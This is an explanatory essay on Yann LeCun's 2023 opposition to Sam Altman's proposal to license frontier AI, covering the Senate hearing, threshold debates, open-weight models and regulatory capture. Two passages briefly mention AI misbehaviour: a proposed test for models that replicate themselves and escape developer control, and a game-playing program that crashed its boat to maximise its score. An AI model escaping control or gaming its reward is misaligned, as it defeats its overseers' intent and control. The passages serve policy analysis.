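# Yann LeCun's opposition to Sam Altman's 2023 proposal for licensing frontier AI

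## Altman's licensing proposal to the Senate, May 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a United States Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, objected that licences would protect the leading companies and stifle open research. In a later post, reproduced in the forum thread *Regulate Us!*, he accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture.

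Altman's company had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its strongest model, GPT-4, in March 2023. LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with two other researchers for their work on neural networks.

Licensing here means making it illegal to develop or release a covered model without a permit, which the regulator can refuse or withdraw. The models at issue are frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability reached at the time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify; most speakers in 2023 called such models "open source". An incumbent is a company already established in a market. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or its leading firms, instead of the public.

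### The hearing

The Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law heard three witnesses: Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University who had long criticized the reliability of systems like ChatGPT. Hendrix (2023) published a rush transcript in *Transcript* on the day of the hearing. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, opened by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Several senators said that Congress had failed to act on social media and should not repeat that mistake with AI. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

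The proposal had a receptive audience. Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, had introduced a bill for a digital commission the year before. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reported that after the hearing, Blumenthal called Altman "night and day compared to other CEOs".

In his opening statement, Altman suggested combining licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. His written version was looser. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements". Registration only requires a developer to tell the government what it is building, whereas a licensing agency can refuse permission.

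Altman was more specific when John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each witness which two or three rules they would impose. He said he would form an agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licences and enforce safety standards. The standards would centre on tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before deployment. One test would check whether a model could replicate itself and escape its developer's control. He would also require independent audits by experts outside both the company and the agency to check whether models met the standards.

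A company would therefore need a license to do the work, and each of its models would need to pass tests before release. These controls are separable, so a government can require pre-release approval for every model without licensing any company.

Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman replied that he loved his current job and offered to recommend people who could. His offer illustrated a weakness of the scheme, since much of the expertise an agency would need was in the companies it would license.

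### Where to draw the line

Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, pointed out that any such law would have to define what it covered. Altman answered that the easiest way would be a compute threshold, based on the amount of computation used to train a model, but that the number would have to change as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a capability threshold, based on what a model can do, which he said would be harder to write but more accurate.

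The main advantage of a computation threshold is that a developer knows before training starts how much computation it plans to use, and so whether it needs a licence. A model's capabilities become clear only once it exists, and sometimes only after many people have used it. But a computation threshold becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed for a given result, a developer can train a model that would have just reached the threshold with half the computation, and no longer needs a licence.

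Pressed for examples of capabilities that should require a licence, Altman named the ability to manipulate or influence a person's behaviour or beliefs, and the ability to help create novel biological agents. The second is a rare and grave capability, but the first is much broader and, read literally, might have covered GPT-4. Marcus had already cited research in which opinionated language models changed their users' views, and Altman had listed the models' power to persuade among his greatest concerns for the coming election.

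Altman did not intend that. He had asked Ossoff to let him send a considered list later, and he had already told Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, that he did not want licensing for what models could do at the time. He wanted it as AI approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though he was not sure how far away that was.

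Below the line, small companies, individual researchers and open-source projects could work under a different framework. Altman told Welch that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that a burden OpenAI could handle might be too much for a smaller company. Smaller developers would be exempt from licensing but would still have to follow some rules. "We still need them to comply with things," he said of startups and open-source efforts, because a smaller model could also do great harm. Fortune (2023) later presented both the exemption and this qualification in an article on regulatory capture.

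Altman also warned Welch that an agency might slow American industry and let China move ahead. That worry later replaced his enthusiasm for regulation. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.* (Goldman, 2025) covered his return to the Senate two years later. In 2026, according to SiliconANGLE, he rejected a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for more regulation.

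### Other positions in the room

Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, compared AI with nuclear power. Companies need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build a reactor, and the commission governs how they build it. Graham argued that an agency that could revoke a licence would give AI companies a reason to do things properly, since it could put them out of business. Altman agreed, and when Welch returned to the reactor comparison he called it a great analogy. The comparison suits the training of the largest models, which takes scarce chips and a great deal of money, but it suits the finished models less well because their weights can be sent as a file, while a reactor stays in place.

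Marcus instead proposed a review like the one the Food and Drug Administration conducts before medicines are sold. A developer would have to make a safety case explaining why its system's benefits outweighed the harms, and qualified outside scientists would examine it. The agency would keep monitoring the system after release and could order a recall. Under this rule, a popular chatbot of modest ability would need review, while an extremely capable model that a company kept for its own research might not. The trigger differed from Altman's because Marcus was concerned about deployment to roughly 100 million people without outside review.

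Montgomery said IBM favoured regulating particular uses of AI, such as in elections or hiring, with the strictest rules where the risk to people is greatest. She did not want a new agency or rules on the technology itself, though when Graham pressed her on licences she allowed that some tools might need one. Hirono found IBM's approach too narrow, because the same model that writes a joke can also write material for election fraud, and it was unclear how a rule about uses could separate the two in advance. She also could not imagine a licensing scheme that would cover such a vast technology, and she observed that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without one.

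Google's position was closer to IBM's than to OpenAI's. AI Impacts (2023), a research group that collected the leading laboratories' policy statements, reproduces Google's June 2023 comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. Google opposed a "Department of AI" and asked that existing regulators handle AI in their own sectors, with technical guidance from a central standards body. So two technology companies far larger than OpenAI declined to support the new regulator that Altman wanted. This is evidence against the idea that the industry was united in seeking licences to protect itself, though it does not settle what OpenAI's own motives were.

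Others raised the risk of regulatory capture before LeCun did. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, said at the hearing that the interests an agency is supposed to regulate usually end up controlling it. He proposed instead letting people harmed by AI sue the companies in federal court. Marcus thought litigation was too slow to rely on alone, but he called capture an obvious danger of an agency, whose rules might accomplish little except to impose a burden that only big companies could bear. Blumenthal added that companies would "run circles" around any agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

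Altman did not dispute any of this, and critics could cite one of his answers in support. When Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, asked whether concentration in the industry was dangerous, Altman saw both dangers and benefits. He said that only a small number of companies would be able to build the most advanced models, and that having fewer of them would make it easier to keep a careful eye on the leading edge. He also said that there had to be enough providers to give consumers a choice, and that these companies needed "incredible scrutiny".

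### Refinements, May to July 2023

Six days after the hearing, Altman and two OpenAI co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), an OpenAI post on systems dramatically more capable than AGI. They expected that developing such systems would eventually require an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries could follow. They thought companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without burdensome mechanisms such as licences or audits. They judged the risks of existing systems to be comparable to those of other internet technologies.

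The proposed threshold sat well above GPT-4, so no existing product, from OpenAI or anyone else, would have needed a licence. Such a scheme could not have protected GPT-4 from the open-weight models of 2023. Any advantage to incumbents would have come later, when a rival tried to cross the threshold. The post also left room for other kinds of rules on existing systems, so Jabberwocking's *Should AI be regulated?* overstates the case when it concludes that Altman did not in practice want anything regulated.

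OpenAI's next statements moved the proposed licensing threshold closer to the capabilities of existing models. In written answers that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2023) published, Altman supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future foundation models, meaning general models that developers can adapt to many tasks, if they were likely to prove more capable than models already shown to be safe. On 12 June, in its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), OpenAI applied the same test to licences to create such models, not only to release them. In a passage that AI Impacts reproduces, it also suggested licensing requirements at the level of the firms that supply computing power. Under this test, the threshold rises as evidence of safety accumulates. A newcomer that only matched a model already shown to be safe would need no licence, so challengers would face less of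 a barrier than under a fixed threshold. Much depends on who decides that a model has been shown to be safe, which the company did not specify.

The most detailed version came in July from twenty-four researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) stated in *Frontier AI Regulation* that neither they nor their employers necessarily endorsed every claim, so the paper is not a statement of OpenAI's policy. They defined frontier models more narrowly than is common, as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety.

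Their argument also counters IBM's, because rules for banks or hospitals do not cover a criminal who has downloaded a model. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that safeguards against misuse can fail after release, and that models spread fast. They cited Meta's language model LLaMA, which the company offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied for it. Within a week, users had posted the weights on public websites.

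Anderljung and colleagues treated licensing as one option, alongside voluntary certification and a regulator that punishes violations after the fact. Requiring a licence to deploy a model would resemble drug approval. Developers might also need a licence to build one, because thieves can steal a model before release and companies use models internally. The paper's authors thought either requirement was justified only for the highest-risk work, where other approaches looked inadequate, and was probably excessive for the systems of 2023. They suggested, as a possible starting point, a blanket exemption for models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. That was perhaps more than anyone had yet used. A developer who could afford that much computation could probably afford to comply too.

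They were franker about the dangers of licensing than Altman had been in the hearing. They warned that it could centralise power in the companies that held licences, and wanted government to be able to stop abuses of market dominance and subsidise compliance for smaller organisations. Regulatory capture was a separate risk, which could arise even if licences were cheap, because regulators depend on the industry for expertise. To limit it, they suggested waiting periods before former regulators could work for the companies they had overseen, independent expert advice, and involving a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking.

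Their position on open-weight models was stricter than the exemption Altman had described to the senators. They called open release a potentially important public good, but thought it might be prudent to hold back frontier models with dangerous capabilities until developers could show that deployment was safe. They also noted that someone could download an open model trained just below a compute threshold and train it past the threshold. One remedy they considered was to set minimal requirements for openly releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, those requirements could apply to models trained with as few as 10²⁴, so an open-source developer who needed no licence could still face rules on publishing its weights.

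## LeCun's case against licensing, June to December 2023

LeCun's earliest documented answer to the licensing proposal came on 13 June 2023, four weeks after the hearing, at an event in Paris where Meta showed its AI research to journalists. According to *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’* (Kahn, 2023), he thought it was a terrible idea to create national and international agencies to license the training of very large models, as OpenAI and Microsoft wanted. He believed the companies in favour were trying to quash competition from open-source models and startups with less money. Kahn paraphrased both opinions, so the article is good evidence of LeCun's views but not of his wording.

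In Paris he objected to licensing agencies. By October he opposed any regulation of AI research and development, which would include a licence to train a model.

On 19 September, LeCun testified to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which was examining AI and national security. He did not mention Altman, licensing or regulatory capture. He argued in his prepared statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), that sharing models openly lets more people build on them and find their flaws, though he conceded that not every model "can or should be open sourced". He welcomed work with regulators on transparency rules and on standards for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. He also praised the voluntary safety commitments that Meta and other companies had made to the White House. Jon Ossoff, who had pressed Altman about thresholds in May, asked LeCun what exactly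 he was proposing. LeCun answered that government should neither make open source mandatory nor regulate it out of existence, according to the committee's official record, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

In October, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, LeCun told the Financial Times, "They want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety." He was referring to leading technology companies that, in his view, trusted only themselves to develop AI safely.

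LeCun named people in an X post dated 29 October in the copy that DailyAI embedded. In the full text, which *Regulate Us!* reproduces, he accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempted regulatory capture. He addressed the post to a fellow academic, identified only as "you". His complaint about that academic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with whom he had shared the Turing Award, was that they were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research.

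LeCun also signed two collective statements. One was Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which drew more than 1,800 signatures. The signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, but argued that proprietary models carry the same risk and that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power. The other was a letter to President Biden from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which was unhappy with the executive order on AI that Biden had just signed. The order set out a plan for testing and approval guidelines. According to an article in the Press Herald, Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, thought that even having to report to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. The letter included a claim that recent advances had solved the problem of AI models being black boxes, whose reasoning nobody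 can inspect. Casado and one of the signatories, the programmer John Carmack, later admitted that this was false.

### Dangerous AI as a distant prospect

LeCun's first argument was that dangerous AI was too remote to regulate. In Paris he compared talking about AI safety to asking people in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, and he repeated the comparison in the Financial Times interview, using 1925 instead. Careful engineering had made jets extremely reliable, he argued, but engineers needed a jet to work on first. He considered the debate about existential risk premature until somebody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat.

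LeCun pointed to the weaknesses of 2023's AI systems as evidence. Language models made things up and could not plan or reason, and no car could teach itself to drive in the 20 hours or so that a 17-year-old needs. He expected developers to abandon language models almost entirely within a few years. He wanted to replace them with "objective-driven" systems, which would plan their answers to satisfy goals and guardrails that people set. If he was right, safety rules designed around language models would soon apply to a technology that developers had mostly stopped using.

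The analogy supports delaying the rules but not going without them, since aviation regulators certify a new aircraft design before it carries passengers. It also does not settle how long to wait. LeCun suggested to the senators that AI might reach human level in a decade or two, though he warned that the number could be wrong. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who testified beside him, thought it would take at least a generation to work out an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI. If both estimates were right, work on such a regulator would have had to begin immediately.

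Neither LeCun nor Altman wanted to license the models of 2023. They disagreed about whether to set up the licensing agency in advance. In an interview with the broadcaster CNBC on 31 October, Hassabis argued for acting early. According to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*, he denied seeking regulatory capture and disagreed with most of what LeCun had written. He worried about present harms such as deepfakes, about malicious people repurposing general systems, and about keeping far more capable systems under control. He did not want to start the conversation about regulation "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

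Hinton and Bengio had both called for a slowdown in the most advanced work. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), which he presented to a Senate forum on 6 December, Bengio stressed the pace of progress by saying that as recently as 2019 the most advanced model could not reliably count to ten. LeCun had answered such warnings in his October post by saying that very few of their academic colleagues believed in the doomsday scenarios, though he cited no survey. The charge of regulatory capture was hard to apply to the two men. Bengio worked at a university, Hinton had left Google in May, and LeCun did not accuse either of seeking a commercial advantage, so his case against their warnings depended on the claim that the danger was remote.

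### Rules for products

LeCun accepted rules on products. Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the committee, asked whether the public should trust companies to test their own models. LeCun replied that this was why regulations existed for products on the market, such as driver-assistance systems and software that analyses medical images. He regarded the underlying models as infrastructure that is not particularly useful until someone adapts it to a task. On that view, rules should apply to finished applications, an approach close to the use-based regulation IBM had proposed in May.

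LeCun added in his October post that regulating research means assuming that researchers are "incompetent, reckless, self-destructive, or evil". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, had already given the senators a counterexample. He described a program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which learned to crash the boat because that was the quickest way to collect points. Ding said the accident happened even though everybody involved had been trying to do the right thing.

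Product rules would also miss models that are stolen before release or used only within a company, two cases that Anderljung and colleagues had raised in July. LeCun could discount these cases only if such models were far off, and his distinction between research and products is much less convincing if they are near.

### The cost of a licence

LeCun's claims about competition do not depend on how far away he thinks dangerous AI is. He told the Financial Times that premature regulation would reinforce the dominance of the big technology companies. A licence involves tests, audits and legal work, and since much of that cost is the same for any applicant, it weighs more on a startup than on Google. If the danger were near, though, a government might still choose licensing and accept weaker competition in exchange for safety.

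Altman's answer was that developers below the threshold would be exempt. OpenAI relied on the same answer in November, when a spokesperson declined to comment for the article that the Press Herald carried but pointed to a post by Altman. He had written that he supported regulation for established companies working on powerful models, and that governments should take care not to damage competition.

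LeCun's testimony and October statements do not reply to the exemption. He came closest in an undated post, a mock summary of his opponents' reasoning that Muffett reproduced in *It’s nice to see Ciaran Martin RTing Yann LeCun on AI Doomerism*. In one step, the opponents notice that open source is popular, so they decide to profess support for it while asking for an agency to oversee it. LeCun treated such assurances as insincere but did not address the threshold itself.

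LeCun could have made a better argument. The exemption would protect people who adapt models, but many of them start from a model that a large company has trained, and LeCun told the senators that only large companies could then afford that training. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, an account of his October post, reports that Llama 2 is roughly level with GPT-3.5 and that its successor is expected to reach GPT-4. Meta's open models were thus advancing about a generation behind OpenAI's and would in time have reached any fixed licensing threshold. If Meta could not get permission to release its next model, everyone building on its models would have to do without it, including those who were exempt.

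The exemption would also be temporary for a new company that set out to rival OpenAI, because it would end if the company succeeded. Mistral AI, a French company with that aim, had raised 105 million euros when it was about four weeks old, as Kahn reported in the same newsletter as his report from Paris.

### Models that nobody can recall

An open-weight developer could not meet some licence conditions. Altman wanted an agency that could revoke licences, and Marcus wanted one that could order recalls. A company that runs a model on its own servers can comply by switching it off, but once it has published the weights, copies remain on machines it does not control. LeCun gave the senators an example when James Lankford, a Republican from Oklahoma, asked about Meta's connection with Alibaba. He said Alibaba had installed Llama 2 and was offering it through its cloud service outside China.

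He does not spell out the argument in his interviews or testimony. He again came closest in the undated post, where he listed a remote kill switch and permanent liability for derived versions of a model among the demands that lead to a ban on open source. The claim holds even if dangerous AI is close, since the copies are no easier to retrieve. But in that case, the difficulty of retrieving them becomes a reason to control release.

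Critics of open release feared that it would make disinformation, cyber warfare and bioterrorism easier. Warner was most worried about elections and financial markets, and about foreign governments using American models for military purposes. For powerful models, Ding preferred OpenAI's arrangement for ChatGPT, in which outside developers use the model through an interface and the company can set rules or block users.

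LeCun replied that open language models had been available for three years and that the harm had not materialised. He described Meta's precautions with Llama 2. The company had removed the most toxic material from the training data, a separate team had spent thousands of hours red-teaming the model, and hackers at the DefCon security conference had tried to break it. Meta also paid people who reported weaknesses. He thought that well-meaning people with AI greatly outnumber malicious ones and have more resources, and he cited how AI had improved the removal of terrorist propaganda.

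Warner granted that openness brings in more testers. Still, the three years of experience came from models weaker than those Altman wanted to license, and Meta can fix a flaw in its next version but not in copies people have already downloaded. The propaganda example also favours the defender, because a social network controls where the material appears. Nobody has that kind of control over a biological weapon. When LeCun told the committee that Meta had vetted the people who could download the original LLaMA, he left out the leak that had made the vetting pointless. Two senators had written to Meta about the leak in June.

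### Control of information and Meta's interest

LeCun said the political danger that kept him awake at night was that, without open AI platforms, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control people's "entire digital diet". He expected AI assistants to mediate everyone's dealings with the digital world and to become the repository of human knowledge. He argued that no single company could cover every language and culture, so a wide range of people would have to contribute, as they do to Wikipedia, and that they could do so only if the platform was open.

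This claim is stronger if powerful AI is near, because those companies would control more, and sooner. But Meta's policy only partly addresses it. Anyone can modify an open model, but as long as only large companies can afford to train one, they decide what to release and when to stop.

Meta had commercial reasons to favour openness. It had no major consumer product in generative AI in June 2023, and the White House had not included it in a meeting with the leading developers. The Decoder suggested that Meta wanted its models to become a kind of operating system for AI applications, like Google's Android for phones. Meta could then earn money from additional services and would have the support of outside developers. In July Meta (2023) published a statement supporting its open approach, whose signatories included academics and the investors Paul Graham, Reid Hoffman and Ben Horowitz. The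 kind of startups these investors fund can build on a free model instead of paying OpenAI for access.

Meta and IBM later led an alliance for more open AI. Scientific American's *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call* disputed their claim to the moral high ground but allowed that they might have a point about their rivals' secrecy.

In his testimony and his October statements, LeCun did not address Meta's own interest. The Decoder defended him, arguing that a researcher of his standing could choose his employer and might have started Meta's open strategy himself. LeCun told the Senate that he advised Meta on AI strategy but did not develop its products or policies. It is therefore plausible that he sincerely held a view that also benefited his company, but he did not allow that the same could be true of Altman.

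### Effects and motives

LeCun made one claim about what licensing would do and another about why companies wanted it. He supported the first with reasoning and a precedent. He told Warner that the internet's infrastructure had started out as commercial software, and that open platforms had won because they were more secure and easier to customise. This precedent shows that open software can beat proprietary software when the law permits both. LeCun gave no example of licensing driving out smaller firms, which he would have needed to show what a licence does to an industry.

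LeCun had less evidence about the companies' motives. He pointed to their lobbying and to what he called their "superiority complex", but he cited no document or private conversation in which an executive admitted to wanting protection from competitors. The lobbying did not prove that motive, since a company that sincerely feared its own product might lobby for the same law.

Hassabis was an odd target on licensing, because Google had opposed a new AI regulator in June. Google's position does not refute LeCun outright, since his post was about the regulation of research in general. Neither point affects his claim about effects, because an agency could entrench the leading companies even if the people who asked for it were sincere.

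## The argument over regulatory capture, 2023 to 2025

LeCun's charge has an economic theory behind it. In 1971 the economist George Stigler, who later won a Nobel Prize, argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. He reasoned that an industry's few firms have a great deal at stake, so they organise to lobby. A bad rule costs each customer only a little, so few customers fight it, and the firms it keeps out may not exist yet. Stigler counted control over the entry of new rivals among the main favours a government can grant, and he used occupational licensing as one of his tests of the theory.

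Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in 1983 why the public goes along with such rules, using the example of bans on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, while bootleggers gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups did not need to cooperate or even meet. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the model to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers, who profit by raising their rivals' costs. It accepts that many of the campaigners are sincere. Under this model, LeCun could therefore be right about the companies while Hinton and Bengio are honest about the danger. But the model does not show whether a rule is good, since a Sunday ban may reduce drinking even if bootleggers profit.

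### The critics of 2023

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied Yandle's model to AI in June 2023, a week before LeCun spoke in Paris. In his account, the bootleggers were the chief executives who would make more money from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Mollman 2023, *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*). Mollman also notes that venture capitalists stand to gain if the startups they fund can challenge the leading companies.

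Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, described a case from his own experience at a conference that September. Benchmark had invested in Tropos Networks, whose wireless technology many mayors hoped to use for free public wi-fi. According to Gurley, lobbyists for Verizon and Comcast then pushed bills through the Pennsylvania legislature that protected the two companies, and similar rules spread to other states. He believed that OpenAI and other incumbents were spreading a negative message about open-source AI because it was their biggest threat. LeCun did not supply a precedent of this kind. In the Tropos case, incumbents used the law against a newcomer, though they lobbied against public wi-fi rather than asking for licences.

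Chris Padilla, who led IBM's government affairs team, also spoke of "classic regulatory capture". As O'Brien (2023) reported in *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*, he compared the warnings about open models with Microsoft's long opposition to open-source programs that competed with Windows and Office. IBM had been on the other side of that dispute since the 1990s, when it began backing the open-source system Linux.

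Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* suggested that OpenAI might want the government to create a competitive advantage that it lacked. In an internal memo that became public in May 2023, the Google engineer Luke Sernau wrote that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage, or "moat", and that open-source developers were overtaking both. Techdirt objected to taking the companies' requests for rules at face value, not to all rules. But Google opposed a new AI regulator a month after the memo became public, so fear of open-source competition did not always lead a company to seek licensing.

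Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, came closest to an admission. He told The Verge in March 2023 that competition was still a more salient reason than safety for keeping OpenAI's work closed, and he said in April that there were "near-term and commercial incentives against open source". He was explaining why OpenAI did not publish its own models, and he did not say in either interview that it wanted to stop other companies from publishing theirs.

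The day after Altman's testimony, the economist Joshua Gans predicted that a startup with a successful product would have to either go through licensing or sell itself to a company that already had a licence. The cost and risk of licensing would lower the price it could demand in a sale. He saw the same pattern in medicine, where biotechnology startups sell to pharmaceutical companies. An exemption for small developers does not remove this effect, because investors pay for what a startup might become. Gans preferred registration, followed by liability for harm that a product causes.

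### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a licence costs every applicant $5 million. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue and 50% for a company with $10 million, so the smaller company probably would not apply. If the law exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train, the smaller company would not need a licence, because it could not spend close to that much on training.

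This protection may not last, because training keeps getting cheaper. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million to train today costs about $17 million after one year and $2.8 million after two. What happens then depends on how the legislature drew the line:

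| | Fixed capability threshold | Fixed compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Small company that trains the $2.8 million model | Needs a licence, which costs more than the training | Needs no licence |
| Capability that the law originally covered | Still under the rule | Escapes the rule |

A fixed capability threshold eventually harms competition in the way LeCun feared. A fixed threshold based on compute or spending avoids that harm but gives up control of the capability. A regulator can avoid both problems by raising the capability threshold over time, as OpenAI suggested in June 2023, but only for capabilities that have turned out to be safe.

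Compute thresholds have another weakness. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's 2023 order set a threshold of 10²⁶. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that both thresholds are based on the assumption that models improve mainly through larger initial training runs. Developers had since found that they could get better results by letting a model reason longer before answering, and a count of training operations may not reflect that gain.

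### Whether capture occurs

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) studied how companies influence American AI policy. Their definition of regulatory capture requires an actual policy, not just lobbying for one. Since Altman's licensing proposal had not become policy in 2023, critics could at most allege attempted capture.

In January and February 2024, researchers conducted 17 interviews with policy experts from government, research and civil society, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. A majority feared that industry would obtain weak rules or no rules, the reverse of what LeCun alleged. In 15 of the interviews, experts described agenda-setting, a form of influence that doesn't require a licence or agency. For example, a company may publish its own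 safety policy, which legislators then use as the model for a law.

Only three interviewees discussed whether AI companies were using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted it. One thought that the companies had not yet commercialised their products well enough for a regulatory moat to be a goal. The other, an economist, said that such barriers did not matter compared with the billion-dollar cost of a training run. In the worked example, a $5 million licence would add 0.5% to that cost. The economist's argument is convincing for companies at the frontier, but less so for those that reach the same capability more cheaply a few years later.

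Two interviewees cited a case on the open-weight side, that of Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. Wei and colleagues also questioned whether some accusations of capture, including LeCun's and Andreessen's, were sincere, because they seemed to serve the accusers' interests.

The study's sample was small and recruited partly through referrals and convenience. The interviews recorded informed opinion at one moment, before the United States had general AI rules to enforce. Interviews with outsiders cannot establish what OpenAI's executives intended in May 2023.

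### Whether licensing would work

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, doubted that a government could enforce licences. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they argued that malicious developers would ignore the requirement, and that catching them would mean monitoring data centres more and more closely as training became cheaper. Their example was Falcon, an open model that took 384 graphics chips and 60 days to train. They put the cost below $1 million, though the hourly rental prices they listed give a range from about $800,000 to $2.3 million before bulk discounts. They thought licensing would gain a few years at most.

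They also argued that licensing would concentrate the industry, which would create its own dangers. If thousands of applications run on one model, a single flaw exposes them all. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, a person it rejects may be unable to find work anywhere.

These two objections are in tension, because a licence that anyone can evade does little to protect an incumbent. Both can hold only if law-abiding startups stay out of the market while criminals and foreign developers carry on, which is possible but would need evidence. A delay of a few years might still be worthwhile if governments and companies used it to prepare defences.

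*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a longer analysis by lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford, examined what a licensing agency would have to do each day. First, the agency would need a standard to test models against. A car regulator can crash a vehicle in ways that resemble real accidents, but a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate. The agency would also have to decide when an update changes a model enough to require a new licence. The Food and Drug Administration had approved 950 AI-enabled medical devices by August 2024, which shows that government can license AI for narrow purposes, but it was still working out which updates an initial approval could cover.

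Guha and colleagues agreed with LeCun that licensing could favour established companies, but they had to rely on evidence from other industries because no country's AI licences had been in force long enough to measure the effect directly. They cited a median cost of $1.1 billion to bring a new drug to market. That figure covers all research and development, so it does not isolate the cost of approval.

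The effect on competition also depends on whom the law covers. In July 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed licensing only dominant platforms, which their bill defined by user numbers and sales. LeCun's objection has little force against such a licence, which burdens incumbents and spares newcomers. The licence is weaker on safety, because Guha and colleagues observed that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a test of market power would not have covered it in time.

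A licensing law would also have to withstand review in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that constitutional protection for speech does not rule out regulating models. But due process would require the government to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, which matters to any agency that wants to revoke a licence.

### Private regulators as a remedy

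Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise in government, independent funding for researchers and stricter ethics rules for officials who move to industry. Most of their interviewees doubted that disclosure of lobbying would be enough.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, wanted to avoid a central regulator. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he agreed that officials would tend to defer to companies that know more than they do. But he thought technology companies had rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He worried as much about other groups, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, who could press a single AI agency to protect their work from automation.

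Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license several private regulators. A developer could choose one of them, meet its safety standards and submit to a yearly audit. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The danger is that developers would all choose the most lenient regulator. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and every developer that regulator had certified would then lose protection.

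Under this plan, a startup could release a model without anyone's permission, which answers the strongest part of LeCun's objection. Large companies would keep some advantage, because certification also has fixed costs, and a startup that could not afford them would face lawsuits from which its certified competitors were protected. Ball proposed limits on staff with industry ties, but developers would still choose who regulated them.

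### OpenAI's conduct after the hearing

OpenAI's record is evidence against the claim that it wanted licences as protection from competitors, a motive that would have given it reason to keep asking for them as competition grew. On 24 May 2023, eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman warned that OpenAI might leave the European Union because of overregulation, as Zhang (2024) recounts in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*. He withdrew the threat within days. In June, Time magazine reported on documents in which OpenAI had urged European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. The AI Act's high-risk duties would have burdened smaller competitors as well, so a company determined to raise barriers might have accepted them.

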